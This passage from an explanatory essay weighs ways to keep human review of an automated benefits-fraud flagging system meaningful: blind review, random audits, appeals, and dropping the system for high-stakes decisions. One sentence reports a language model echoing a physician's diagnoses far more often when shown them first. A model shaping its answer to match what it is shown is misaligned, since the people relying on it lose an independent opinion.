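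Reviewers can also decide before they see the output, so that the score can't influence them. But a benefits reviewer knows that every claim in her queue was flagged, so the agency would have to hide the score and mix in unflagged claims. With equal numbers of each, her work doubles. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach. Seeing the physician's answer first can also affect a language model's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. An agency that wants two independent opinions must therefore collect both before sharing either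 with the other party.

For small decisions that are easy to reverse, an organisation could let the system decide, tell people so, and audit a random sample. The audit would give a good measure of the system's accuracy, but it would correct only the errors in the sample. If the benefits agency audited 200 of its 1,000 flags, it would find about 60 wrong ones and leave about 240 claimants with a wrong demand. In the UK, the agency would also have to provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions. The ICO offers employers these safeguards as the alternative to involving a person meaningfully in every decision.

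Appeals can help only those of the 240 who file one. If a fifth of them appealed and all won, 192 would still pay money they don't owe. According to ProPublica, Cigna may save millions of dollars a year because patients don't appeal. A stronger process would keep paying the claimant until someone who hasn't seen the score decides the appeal. The first letter would also state the fact behind the decision, for example "we counted two payments of €620 from your employer in September", because the cleaner can spot that mistake in seconds but can't argue with a score of 74.

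If a wrong decision could cost someone their home, the reviewers have no time to open the file, and an appeal would come too late, the organisation should not use the system for that decision. The benefits agency would then go back to choosing claims at random for its caseworkers to check. With the same 125 hours, they would find about 31 overpayments a month, far fewer than the model flags, but the agency would no longer stop payments that nobody has checked.
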